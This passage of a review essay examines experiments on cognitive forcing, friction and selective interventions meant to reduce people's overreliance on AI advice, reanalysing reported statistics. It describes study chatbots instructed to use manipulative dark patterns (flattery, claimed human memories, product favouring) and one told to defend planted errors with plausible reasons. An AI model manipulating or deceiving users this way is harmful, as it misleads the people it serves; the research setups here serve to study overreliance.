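| Cognitive load of the whole task | None | – |
| Mental demand of the questions | Assumptions lower than both | *r* = 0.12 |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Both higher than assumptions | *r* = 0.17 |
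| | Both higher than what-if | *r* = 0.10 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the group that answered them differed significantly only from the what-if group. These two groups had the lowest and highest rates of overreliance, and judging by the effect size, the gap between them was at most about 20 percentage points. People who got no questions fell in between, so what-if questions may have caused part of the gap by making people worse at noticing faults. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between assumptions questions and no questions.

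More people revised their ratings after assumptions questions than after no questions, but the measure counted any change as reconsideration, even a higher rating for a faulty draft. The difference was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for individual differences and for each person doing several tasks.

Dropouts may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at nearly equal sizes. But 60 people finished in the group with no questions and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the assumptions group must have dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who remained would have looked more careful than the original group. The questions are probably not why people left, since 59 people finished in the group that answered both kinds.

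### A contradiction in the analysis

The preprint also contains a second analysis of accuracy, which adjusts for the task and participants' traits. Based on the published figures, it gives the opposite result.

| | No questions | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted accuracy, as published | 52% | 33% | 58% | 42% |

In the unadjusted results, the group asked about assumptions was the most accurate, followed by the group asked both types of question, the group asked none and the group asked what-if questions. The adjusted figures reverse that order. They also reverse the results by task, with people's feedback on drafts with planted faults less accurate before adjustment but more accurate after it.

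Most likely, the statistical model predicted errors and the paper labelled them as correct answers. Ghosh and colleagues themselves interpret the result as showing that assumptions questions made mistakes less likely. If so, the error rate was 33% with assumptions questions and 52% with none. The odds of an error were then 0.45 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75), which would be better evidence for assumptions questions than the unadjusted comparison. But if the published labels are correct, the questions made correct answers considerably less likely.

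The paper reports a corrected *p* value of 0.33 for this comparison, which fits neither reading. The published interval implies a value of about 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper still appears to be a preprint, so peer reviewers may not have examined these discrepancies. Sarkar's list, *Publications & related shenanigans*, updated in September 2026, does not include it. Until someone checks the data, the claim that assumptions questions reduce overreliance is plausible but unconfirmed.

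### How much effort the questions took

Participants rated their workload after every task with a version of the NASA Task Load Index. The researchers averaged the ratings for mental demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. These averages did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.39). They did differ between tasks, and participants found the warm-up clearly easier than the rest, so the scale could detect at least some differences in effort.

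The average is still a rough measure. People who felt more successful gave a higher number on the item about success, which would count as a heavier load unless the researchers reversed the score. The measures of effort were also all ratings, which don't show how much extra time people spent. A person can spend several extra minutes on questions without finding them hard, and an employer paying for that time would want to know how long it was.

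Participants in the three groups with questions also rated how demanding the questions were. They rated the assumptions questions least demanding, though not significantly less so than the what-if questions. There is no sign that the more demanding questions gave more protection from bad advice. People who answered what-if questions, alone or after assumptions questions, caught no more faults than people who answered assumptions questions alone. This suggests that a given level of protection does not require a fixed amount of effort.

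Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because every step in a plan already contains assumptions, which a reader can judge one at a time. To answer a what-if question, she has to imagine a change and follow it through the remaining steps. They expect what-if questions to be more useful in programming, for example, when someone is testing how finished code handles unusual cases.

The planted faults also put what-if questions at a disadvantage. Asking what would happen if a step failed draws attention to how useful the step is. But in the report on the app, the fifth step caused harm when it succeeded. In the council summary, the fault was a missing step, so nobody could choose it from a list of existing steps.

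### Which questions people found helpful

People who answered both the what-if and the assumptions questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings. The what-if questions alone seem to have come second, and their lead over the assumptions questions alone was not significant. These ratings do not support the abstract's claim that participants perceived the what-if questions as most helpful.

People who answered both kinds of question found them more helpful than people who answered only assumptions questions did, but they were no better at catching faults. Perhaps they took the extra work as a sign that their review was thorough.

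In a separate study that compared the questions more directly, 12 people thought aloud while reviewing drafts with assumptions questions, what-if questions and no questions. Six liked the assumptions questions best and four the what-if questions, which is the reverse of what the abstract suggests. One complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". Three criticised the assumptions questions, typically because the AI's reasoning already seemed clear to them.

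Only one of the 12 participants liked having no questions best, although Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to prefer interfaces that require less thinking. But the participants were talking to a researcher who was studying the questions, so they may have answered politely. They also reviewed the same two drafts three times, so they knew the material by the second round. Two said they would rather not have the questions in their everyday work.

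### Asking both kinds of question

The researchers suggest that answering both kinds of question may have divided people's attention too much. If the adjusted figures are error rates, a simpler explanation also fits, which is that each kind of question had a similar effect with or without the other. Assumptions questions lowered the error rate from 52% to 33% on their own and from 58% to 42% alongside what-if questions. What-if questions raised it by six points on their own and by nine points alongside assumptions questions.

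On this reading, the two kinds of question did not interfere with each other. One kind helped and what-if questions did slight harm or nothing, so the combination had an effect in between. The increases for what-if questions are small enough to be due to chance. Either way, a designer has no reason to add them to this kind of task.

### Need for cognition and open-mindedness

Before the tasks, participants completed a six-item questionnaire on need for cognition and a 13-item one on open-minded thinking. Need for cognition had no clear relation to accuracy. The odds ratio for each additional point was 1.21 (0.98 to 1.48), which could mean slightly more correct answers or slightly more errors, depending on how the labelling problem is resolved.

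Open-minded thinking was more strongly related to accuracy, with an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.60 to 0.86). As published, this means open-minded people were less accurate, which would be surprising. If the labels are reversed, they made fewer errors, much as open-minded people learned more in the study of contrastive explanations. Open-minded people in the writing tasks were also less likely to revise their ratings after the questions, perhaps because they had judged the drafts carefully the first time and had less to correct.

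Neither result shows who benefited from the questions. To find out, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the differences between the groups depended on participants' traits, a test the 2021 paper did not report. They found no significant dependence for accuracy (*p* = 0.27) or revised ratings (*p* = 0.08). These tests are weak evidence that forcing helps everyone equally, because they combined several traits and, with about 50 people in each group, could have detected only large differences.

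### Clues in the assumptions questions

The two kinds of question targeted different skills, and they also differed in wording and format. What-if questions used the same wording for every task and asked for a written answer. Assumptions questions offered options written with GPT-4o for each step of the plan, and some options came close to describing the planted fault. For the council summary that left out the action items, one option under the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". Participants opened more than one step on average, so some probably saw this option.

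Unlike the designs in the meal experiment, these questions added information, so a person who caught the fault may have analysed the plan's argument or may have taken a hint from the question. Participants' descriptions of their own thinking do not show which happened. Those with assumptions questions most often showed signs of hypothesis testing, and those with what-if questions most often showed signs of argument analysis. This is the opposite of what the researchers intended, although the difference was not significant.

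Questions that hint at a plan's fault are acceptable in a working product if the product can produce them. In the study, the researchers told GPT-4o to put a particular fault into each faulty plan, and all participants saw the same prepared plans, drafts and questions. In ordinary use, the model that writes the questions may also have made the mistake, and it may not detect the bad assumption behind it. A test with unplanned errors would show whether the questions still point people towards what is wrong.

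## Added friction in chatbots

A chatbot designer can add friction to every exchange, for example by requiring longer prompts or showing each answer for only a few seconds, whereas questions about a plan interrupt a person once, after the AI has written a draft. Some of the extra effort goes into the task, such as working out an argument or checking a claim, and the rest goes into using the interface, such as holding down keys or typing filler to satisfy a rule. In their 2026 study of chatbots, Chen and Gero considered friction productive only when it directed effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's answer.

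### Six chatbot designs

Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of six designs.

- **Minimum prompt length:** prompts needed at least 20 words, and the answer was at most about half as long as the prompt.
- **Tentative reply:** users drafted their own answer before the chatbot commented on it and added to it.
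- **Four keys:** the answer stayed blurred unless users held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which took both hands.
- **Timed access:** users moved a slider to see the answer for 15 seconds at a time and could not copy it.
- **One sentence:** the chatbot wrote a single sentence per turn.
- **Questions only:** the chatbot replied with questions that challenged the user's premises.

After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and how much the text felt like their own. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they wrote down as much of each paragraph as they could remember. The table shows average differences from the ordinary chatbot. People using that chatbot took 3.15 minutes, rated their ownership at 2 out of 5 and recalled 38% of their text.

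| Design | Workload | Minutes | Ownership | Recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum prompt length | +5.73 | +3.41 | +1.92 | +23 |
| Timed access | +5.65 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.21 | +29 |
| Questions only | +5.59 | +2.96 | +2.25 | +40 |
| One sentence | +4.56 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.38 | +21 |
| Four keys | +4.55 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.00 | +23 |
| Tentative reply | +2.13 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.04 | +7 |
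| No AI | +3.44 | +1.33 | +2.71 | +50 |

All six designs made people work harder, take longer and feel more ownership, and five improved recall. Every difference was statistically significant except the effect of the tentative reply on recall.

These gains are less impressive when compared with the last row, which shows people who wrote without AI. They felt more ownership and remembered more than people using any of the six designs. They also finished sooner, and they rated their workload lower than people using any design except the tentative reply. Someone who mainly wants to feel ownership of a short text and remember it would do better to write it without AI. The chatbot may have improved the paragraphs, but Chen and Gero did not measure their quality.

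In a second memory test, participants had to pick out a sentence they had written from among four options. The published averages imply that 15 of the 24 people chose correctly with the ordinary chatbot, 23 with questions only and all 24 with one-sentence answers. No other design improved results significantly, and neither did writing without AI, which is odd if the test measured how much of the wording people had produced themselves. Each person answered only one question per design, so the differences may be mostly due to chance.

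Chen and Gero did not test whether people accepted wrong advice. They planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, and most of the topics were matters of opinion. A person can feel that a paragraph is hers and remember it well even if it repeats a false claim from the chatbot.

### How users worked around the constraints

Participants could easily meet the minimum prompt length without thinking any harder. Chen and Gero noticed this while refining the design and added a check for repeated text. Even so, one participant reached the minimum by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers into new prompts.

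Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, describe a gentler version from their earlier work, in which people with short prompts had to hold down the submit button for a few seconds. This also led to longer prompts. Users could hold the button instead of writing more, so they had less reason to type filler.

When the chatbot could answer in only one sentence, people split their requests into smaller ones and sent an average of 6.0 prompts per paragraph, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked in turn for a thesis statement, the first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. This may have helped them plan the argument, but it is also a way to have the chatbot write the whole paragraph one sentence at a time.

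The four-key and timed designs led some people to request shorter answers, such as "a short set of bullets", that they could read before the text disappeared. Another participant largely stopped using the chatbot's text when access was timed, saying "I just wrote it myself." This participant relied less on the AI, but that does not show that anyone examined the answer more carefully.

### Why the researchers dropped long delays

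Chen and Gero also tried hiding each answer until after a long wait, but dropped this design before the experiment. They thought the wait was too long for the short exchanges of a chat and might feel like a punishment. In their view, long waits suit apps meant to discourage use, but they wanted people to keep using the chatbot and stay involved.

This was a judgment about design, and the experiment provides no evidence on delays. The concern is still reasonable because a chatbot user would have to wait after every message. People sent the ordinary chatbot two prompts per paragraph, so the 30-second wait from the meal experiment would have added about a minute to a three-minute task.

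### Warnings about manipulation

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people follow a chatbot that is trying to steer them, a question closer to overreliance. The 150 participants planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then used it to research a presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern, meaning a tactic that manipulates the user, at ten of the 28 turns. It flattered people, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics they had not raised, encouraged harmful behaviour or favoured a product. In one case, it described a hotel warmly and gave only one plain sentence to a cheaper, better-rated one.

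A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation. For two of the five groups of 30 people, the dog barked when it detected a dark pattern, named the type and asked the participant to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about dark patterns before they started, and one of them also had to write an example. Compliance is the share of manipulated choices in which people did what the chatbot favoured.

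| Group | Compliance | *p* against no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Same warning, required reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. The effect was clearest in the hotel choice, where 50% of people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

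Compliance did not differ significantly between the two groups that saw warnings (*p* = 0.194), so the result does not show that requiring a reply made the warning worse. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the reply's effect could have been anywhere from a one-point drop in compliance to a 20-point rise. Compared with no protection, the warning with a reply could have reduced compliance by anywhere from zero to 18 points. The study would have needed about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point difference between the two warnings.

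The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, while a quick warning can change a decision without much deliberation. They present this as a hypothesis, because they measured neither attention nor mental load. They also wonder whether people who had to respond ended up justifying the chatbot's suggestion to themselves.

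The number of warnings may be a simpler explanation. The published error rates imply that the dog barked about 13 times per person, including about four times when the researchers had not scheduled any manipulation. People in the reply group therefore had to answer a warning on nearly every other turn, and almost a third of these warnings were apparently false alarms. The researchers set no minimum length for the reply, so people could continue after typing a single letter.

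Compliance is also an imperfect measure of overreliance. The worse hotel was a bad choice, but a suggestion that follows a compliment may be good. The published results leave out the choices participants made at neutral turns, so they do not show whether the warnings also made people reject sound advice. The warnings did not lead people to report more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

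### Writing with wrong AI text

An earlier experiment, reported in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2024), did plant errors in the AI's text. To produce examples for training a language model, 34 employees of a large company answered eight questions about personnel policy. For each question, they had a reference document and a suggested answer from an AI. Four of the suggestions sounded plausible but had no basis in the document.

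The researchers gave each participant one of three designs for half of the questions. One group wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's, another read the document before seeing the conversation, and the third saw highlights on passages that resembled the AI's answer. Highlighting is more an aid than a form of cognitive forcing, because it does not interrupt the user.

Four of the researchers graded the final answers with six yes-or-no questions. The average score was 5.77 when the suggestion was correct and 4.34 when it was wrong. None of the designs significantly reduced this gap. The overall improvement in quality that the paper lists among its contributions was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.08).

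The designs had little overreliance to reduce. Participants had the document in front of them and were told to check the AI's answer against it. They used the AI's text on 92% of the questions where it was correct and only 13% of those where it was wrong. That 13% is about 18 wrong suggestions in the whole experiment, spread over three designs that were each on half of the time. The lack of a detectable benefit is therefore weak evidence against forcing.

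The experiment is more informative about how people overrely when they write. In the meal experiment, people had to choose between the rice and the beans, but a written answer can include both the AI's error and the correct information. One question was whether an employee could use the company's credit card to book a hotel for a private trip. The AI wrongly said yes, and one participant kept that sentence but added the correct rule, to use a personal card. Ashktorab and colleagues repeatedly saw this kind of contradiction, including among people who already had a correct answer.

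Writing an answer first also did not always protect people from wrong advice. One participant wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information", but then replaced this with a version of the AI's unsupported answer.

Ashktorab and colleagues warn that forcing people to write first may tire them, so that they rely on the AI when they get the chance. On the questions where their design was switched off, people in the write-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. But this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the two groups consisted of different people, so the result is only a reason to look for the effect in future experiments.

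### Six designers who reacted differently

In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop designers from settling too early on an AI's ideas. They watched six designers, three of them students, come up with products for students in four seven-minute sessions. The AI's ideas appeared normally in the first session. In the second, the interface hid every other word. In the third, the words appeared slowly, one at a time, and in the fourth, the AI described its idea as a cryptic metaphor.

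Some designers enjoyed the friction. One called the metaphors a "mini-game", and another thought of ideas while waiting for the words to appear. Two objected to all or most of it. One of them, P4, had copied the AI's ideas word for word in the first session and said, "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying." Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the users who most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

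This claim rests mainly on P4. The researchers also argue that the two designers who objected had shown less tolerance for ambiguity in earlier interviews than the four who did not. But if two of the six designers had low tolerance, there is a 1 in 15 chance that the same two would object by coincidence. The researchers judged tolerance from interview remarks instead of a standard questionnaire. One remark they classified as low tolerance was "I use it when I just really can't be bothered", which could equally describe a lack of time or interest.

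Two of the six designers objected, which is consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 78% of all designers objecting. All six went through the sessions in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may just have been tired by then.

The idea counts offer little evidence that people who accept friction benefit from it. The six designers produced 34 ideas in the ordinary session, 23 with hidden words, 33 with slow text and 32 with metaphors. One designer who welcomed the challenge went from five ideas in the ordinary session to one in each of the others. Another designer, P4, had as many ideas with slow text as in the ordinary session. The counts don't measure originality, which the researchers hoped to improve.

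In the meal experiment, the group that objected to forcing also followed more wrong advice. But its members enjoyed effortful thinking, whereas P4 wanted to get the ideas quickly and move on. If people who need friction do tend to reject it, they may have quite different reasons.

### Does it matter where the effort goes?

Chen and Gero's experiment suggests that effort can help memory even when it isn't spent on the task itself. Participants rated the four-key and timed designs as the most physically demanding, and one said that they made people think about how to deal with "this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Yet timed access improved recall more than any other design except questions only. Drafting a tentative reply, which is clearly work on the task, was the only design that did not significantly improve recall.

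A better predictor of these results is whether people could use a finished answer from the chatbot. In the design where people drafted a reply first, the chatbot could still give them complete prose to copy. The other designs withheld finished prose, limited its length or made it hard to copy, so people had to write or assemble more of the paragraph themselves. Chen and Gero similarly suggest that an initial contribution is not enough if the AI then does the rest. This explanation was formed after the results were known and is based on only six designs, so it needs a new test.

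The distinction doesn't predict frustration well either. Frustration rose by 7.5 points with timed access, where the extra work was mostly in the interface, and by 7.6 points with the minimum prompt length, which was meant to make people think about what they wanted to say. The minimum had that effect on one participant, who said "most points would come from my thoughts", but another was writing "things for the sake of writing things". The same rule produced both kinds of effort, so a designer can't tell from the interface alone which kind a user will make.

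The required reply in the *AI Watchdog* experiment has the same ambiguity. One person might use it to reconsider the hotel, while another types "ok" to dismiss the dog. Because the reply had no detectable benefit, researchers can call it effort on the interface, but if it had helped, they could have called it effort on the task. To predict results with this distinction, they would have to classify each person's replies before looking at what that person chose.

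## Forcing only some users or some decisions

Friction in a chatbot takes up people's time whether the AI is right or wrong. A designer could save some of that time by using cognitive forcing only for certain decisions or users, but would need a rule for when it is worthwhile and a signal that shows when the rule applies.

### When forcing is worthwhile

Let *q* be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, *G* the accuracy people gain from forcing when it is wrong, *L* the accuracy they lose when it is right, and *c* the cost of the extra effort in the same units. Forcing is worthwhile when

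*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*.

Forcing improves accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 21% with the gain (*G* = 0.19) and implied loss (*L* = 0.05) from the 2021 meal experiment. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so forcing would add about one correct answer per hundred decisions, and it would be worthwhile only if the extra effort mattered less than that one answer.

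These figures illustrate the rule but don't predict results elsewhere. The estimated loss is so uncertain that it could be zero, in which case forcing would raise accuracy at any error rate. The gain and the loss may also change with the error rate. People who rarely see a mistake might stop looking for one even during a forced pause, or they might accept more of the mistakes that do occur, which would give forcing more to prevent.

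If accepting wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as rejecting right advice, *kG* replaces *G* in the rule. The published means are rounded, so the loss could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points. The table gives the break-even error rate for losses of 3, 5 and 7 points, leaving out effort.

| Harm of an error on wrong advice, compared with one on right advice | Loss of 3 points | Loss of 5 points | Loss of 7 points |
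|---|---|---|---|
| Half as great | 24% | 34% | 42% |
| Equal | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| 5 times as great | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 20 times as great | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The rule also applies to single decisions, since most systems make more errors on some kinds of cases than on others. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, 30 of them in the 100 cases it marks as uncertain. With the 2021 figures, forcing every decision would gain about 10 correct answers and lose about 48. Forcing only the uncertain cases would gain about 6 and lose about 4, a net benefit of only about two correct answers in 1,000, and would not address the 20 errors in the other cases.

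### Choosing the type of help for each question

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested selective help in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on earlier users' answers to choose which help to give. In reinforcement learning, a program estimates which action brings the most reward in each situation, or state.

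Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The state recorded whether the participant was high or low in need for cognition, whether the AI was uncertain, and which of four concepts the question tested, such as safety or the person's goal. It also recorded how well the participant had done on that concept so far and on three opening questions without help. There were 64 states, because the concept had four possible values and the other four variables had two each. The program could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or advice on request. Only advice on request is one of the forcing designs from 2021, although people who get no help also have to think for themselves.

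The reward was (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*. Here *p* is 1 if the participant answered the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if she later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts the reward from immediate accuracy alone to learning alone.

To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people largely random help on 24 questions each. When optimizing for immediate accuracy, the program used only the result of the current question, so its policy was a table of the help that had worked best in each state. The data averaged only about 13 answers per combination of state and action, so some entries probably reflect chance.

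The researchers then tested the policies on new participants, 316 in the first experiment and 964 in the second. In both, people with the accuracy policy were significantly more accurate than people who saw a recommendation and explanation every time, whether they were high or low in need for cognition. In the first experiment, the high group reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In the second, the low group reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, the low group learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but this result was not replicated in the second.

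The accuracy policy often withheld help when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the researchers had used the correct answers to label the AI "uncertain" exactly when it was wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Since there were only two options, a system with this information could have recommended the other one and been right every time. The experiments therefore show how well people do when a system can hide its own mistakes, which a system that is confidently wrong cannot do.

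It is also unclear whether need for cognition was worth including. Participants who used an optimised policy all got the version for their own group, so the researchers could not see how they would have done with the other. The policies optimised for learning differed significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.002), but those optimised for immediate accuracy did not (*p* = 0.10).

When advice was available at the press of a button, people low in need for cognition looked at it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. The button therefore helped the low group very little.

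### Finding the people who overrely

A designer can also select users by how they respond to wrong advice. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), participants played a doctor with 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, each by solving a logic puzzle. In the first half of the experiment, the AI gave a deliberately wrong suggestion on every fourth puzzle. The researchers called the half of the participants who followed more of these suggestions "overreliers".

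After two probes, which took about six minutes, a statistical model put 92% of participants in the correct group. Response times and personality questionnaires did not improve on this. The 92% may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers defined the groups by behaviour on all the questions in the first half, apparently including the probes.

They used data from an earlier study to design a policy for each group. Overreliers saw the AI's suggestion immediately when the AI was certain and got no AI help when it was uncertain, which here too meant that its suggestion was wrong. The others saw suggestions immediately in nearly every case, because they could often detect a wrong one and still use it to reach the answer quickly. They had to answer first only when the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain.

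The first experiment tested these policies on 147 people in the second half of each person's session. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

| | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for their own group | +4 | +3 |
| Policy for the other group | +2 | 0 |
| Suggestion always shown immediately | −3 | +8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues applied the policies after only two probes. Overreliers were then more accurate with their own policy than with the alternatives, which is unsurprising because people who tend to follow wrong advice do better when they don't see it. The more useful finding for a designer is that the other, more careful users did about equally well with every policy, so they got no detectable benefit from one tailored to them.

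People's use of the AI also depended on the kind of help they had seen earlier in the session. This could be a problem for systems like the one in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which learns a separate policy for each person as she works. If the help changes how she uses the AI, what the system learned about her at the start may no longer hold.

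### A second click for people who outperform the model

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested a simpler method that did not require knowing which answers were wrong. They asked 100 people multiple-choice questions on four topics and let them click a button to see a language model's answer.

Fifty-three participants saw a second button on any topic where they had beaten the model's average in a five-question quiz. Above the button were a comparison of their expected score with the model's and a question asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The researchers had deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on foreign policy and computer science.

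| | Foreign policy | Maths | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, approximately | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| People who got the second button | 42 of 53 | 49 of 53 | 12 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Participants' accuracy, ordinary interface | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Participants' accuracy, selective friction | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often on all four topics, including biology, where nobody got the second button. Their accuracy did not change significantly on any topic.

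The effect on biology should concern designers, because the model was much better at biology than the participants were, and they should have consulted it more. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had read about the model's poor record on other topics assumed it was poor at biology too, or that the messages made them more confident in themselves. Biology accuracy was the same in both groups, but judging by the standard errors, the experiment could have missed a loss of about 12 points.

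Five questions are also too few to measure expertise well. Someone whose true accuracy in maths was 30%, the same as the model's, would have a 47% chance of getting at least two of the five right and being told she was better than the model.

The message may have mattered more than the extra click. One participant called the message "a major factor" in deciding not to look. If the message did matter more, a designer could show people the two scores without requiring the extra click.

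### Signals that could trigger forcing

The AI's uncertainty is the most obvious trigger for forcing because it is an estimate of *q*, the chance that the advice is wrong. Other signals describe the user and are useful only if they predict how much she would gain or lose from forcing.

Uncertainty fails as a trigger when the AI is confidently wrong. The interface doesn't interrupt the user, who may take the lack of interruption as a sign that the advice is safe, much as the Danish eye doctors hurried through images their system had marked green. The problem is worse with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these models can present fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts, and cannot reliably express uncertainty.

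This failure also matters for regulation. According to a news article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca pointed out that rules such as the EU's AI Act assume that adding a human decision-maker to an algorithm will reduce errors. Human oversight is most valuable for errors the system has not flagged, but a trigger based on uncertainty would not prompt people to look for them.

Need for cognition does not reliably predict who overrelies. In the 2021 meal experiment, people high in it followed more wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace than people low in it, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that people low in it are more likely to overrely. Among the people treating aliens, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition (*p* = 0.04). An earlier study with similar puzzles, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time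 Pressure* (2023), found that people's rates of overreliance were stable during a session but only marginally correlated with personality traits. Forcing only people low in need for cognition would therefore have targeted the more overreliant group in the alien task but the less overreliant group in the meal task.

People's self-reported trust in the AI may be more useful because it can change during a session. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every question. Doctors whose own diagnosis differed from the AI's switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In a separate test, laypeople answering science questions had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice whenever their trust was above 8, which reduced overreliance.

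No group had to wait every time, so the test does not show that selective pauses work better than constant ones. Another experiment in the same paper gives some indirect support for selectivity, because explanations of why the AI might be wrong helped more when people saw them only at moments of high trust than when they saw them on every question. However, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether the selective version differed significantly from no intervention, not from constant explanations.

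Asking for a trust rating after every question also adds friction. The researchers tried to infer trust from how people used the interface, but could not do it accurately enough. They tested the pause only with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, so they do not know how well it would work with an overconfident one.

A system could look for signs of overreliance in users' behaviour, without asking them extra questions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how much these affected people's work.

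In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied heavily usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who overrelied little did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In two of the tasks, careful reading at the start was also associated with low overreliance.

Repeated copying is easy to detect, but it is a sign of reliance in general rather than overreliance specifically. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs from a chatbot with planted errors will paste many of the errors, so the task itself partly creates the link between copying and overreliance. With a more accurate chatbot, the same behaviour might be a sensible way to save time. Participants also had to use the chatbot, and the time limits made it hard to finish without it. Liu and colleagues applied each person's overreliance score for the whole task to every stretch of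 that person's behaviour, so they could not tell whether a particular paste contained an error.

The patterns also varied between tasks. In the survival task, overreliant users repeatedly switched between the chatbot and the answer page, which a trigger for copying would not have caught. Nobody has yet tested whether interrupting people who behave in these ways improves their decisions.

### The objection that forcing is too simple

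In her 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica wrote that research on cognitive forcing had disappointed her. She first asked whether "all you have to do is interrupt people". If a pause is enough, the problem no longer seems hard, and researchers may have been wrong to assume that people were making deliberate decisions in the first place. She thinks the harder problems are those in which people reason deliberately but from beliefs or intuitions that mislead them.

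She also argued against her own reaction, saying that the problems forcing addresses are important and that it is better to admit an interruption improved decisions than to credit a sophisticated explanation. If something so simple has a large effect, she wrote, the field probably still has easy gains to find and needs more work.

One reader doubted that these interventions are as easy as they sound. The reader had once driven to work for 45 minutes without paying attention, and argued that researchers should ask why people don't already interrupt themselves. The work on selective forcing supports this doubt, because a pause is easy to build but none of these studies found a reliable way to decide when to use it.

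Jessica is still right that some errors survive careful thought. In one pattern that Liu and colleagues linked to high overreliance, nine people hesitated before asking the chatbot about the survival task, then accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons. These people had already stopped to think, so a source other than the chatbot would probably have helped them more than another pause.

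### Is it fair to force only some people?

Applying cognitive forcing only to some decisions is easier to defend than applying it only to some users. If an interface interrupts everyone who sees a doubtful X-ray, two radiologists with the same image do the same amount of work. If it interrupts only some users, one radiologist may have to work harder than the other for the same result, and the designer should explain why to her.

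Low need for cognition is a weak reason to force some users and not others. A designer would need to know that these users gain more from forcing or lose less, and the evidence shows neither. The measure is also crude, since a median split puts half of all users in the low group, including people who barely differ from those just above the line. If high scores let people skip the waiting, some would also claim to enjoy thinking more than they do.

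Trait-based forcing could also add to the intervention-generated inequality that the researchers worried about in 2021. People who had to wait or work without advice would complete fewer tasks, so they would earn less if they were paid by the task. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use information about workers' skill or motivation to discriminate against them. They argue that the people who use such a system should set its goals and decide which of their characteristics it may track.

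Expertise seems a more relevant reason to force only some users, but it can also be unfair. Collins and colleagues point out that if expertise differs between legally protected groups, their method would make some groups work harder than others to see the same answer. In their design, the people who had done better in the quiz had to make the extra click.

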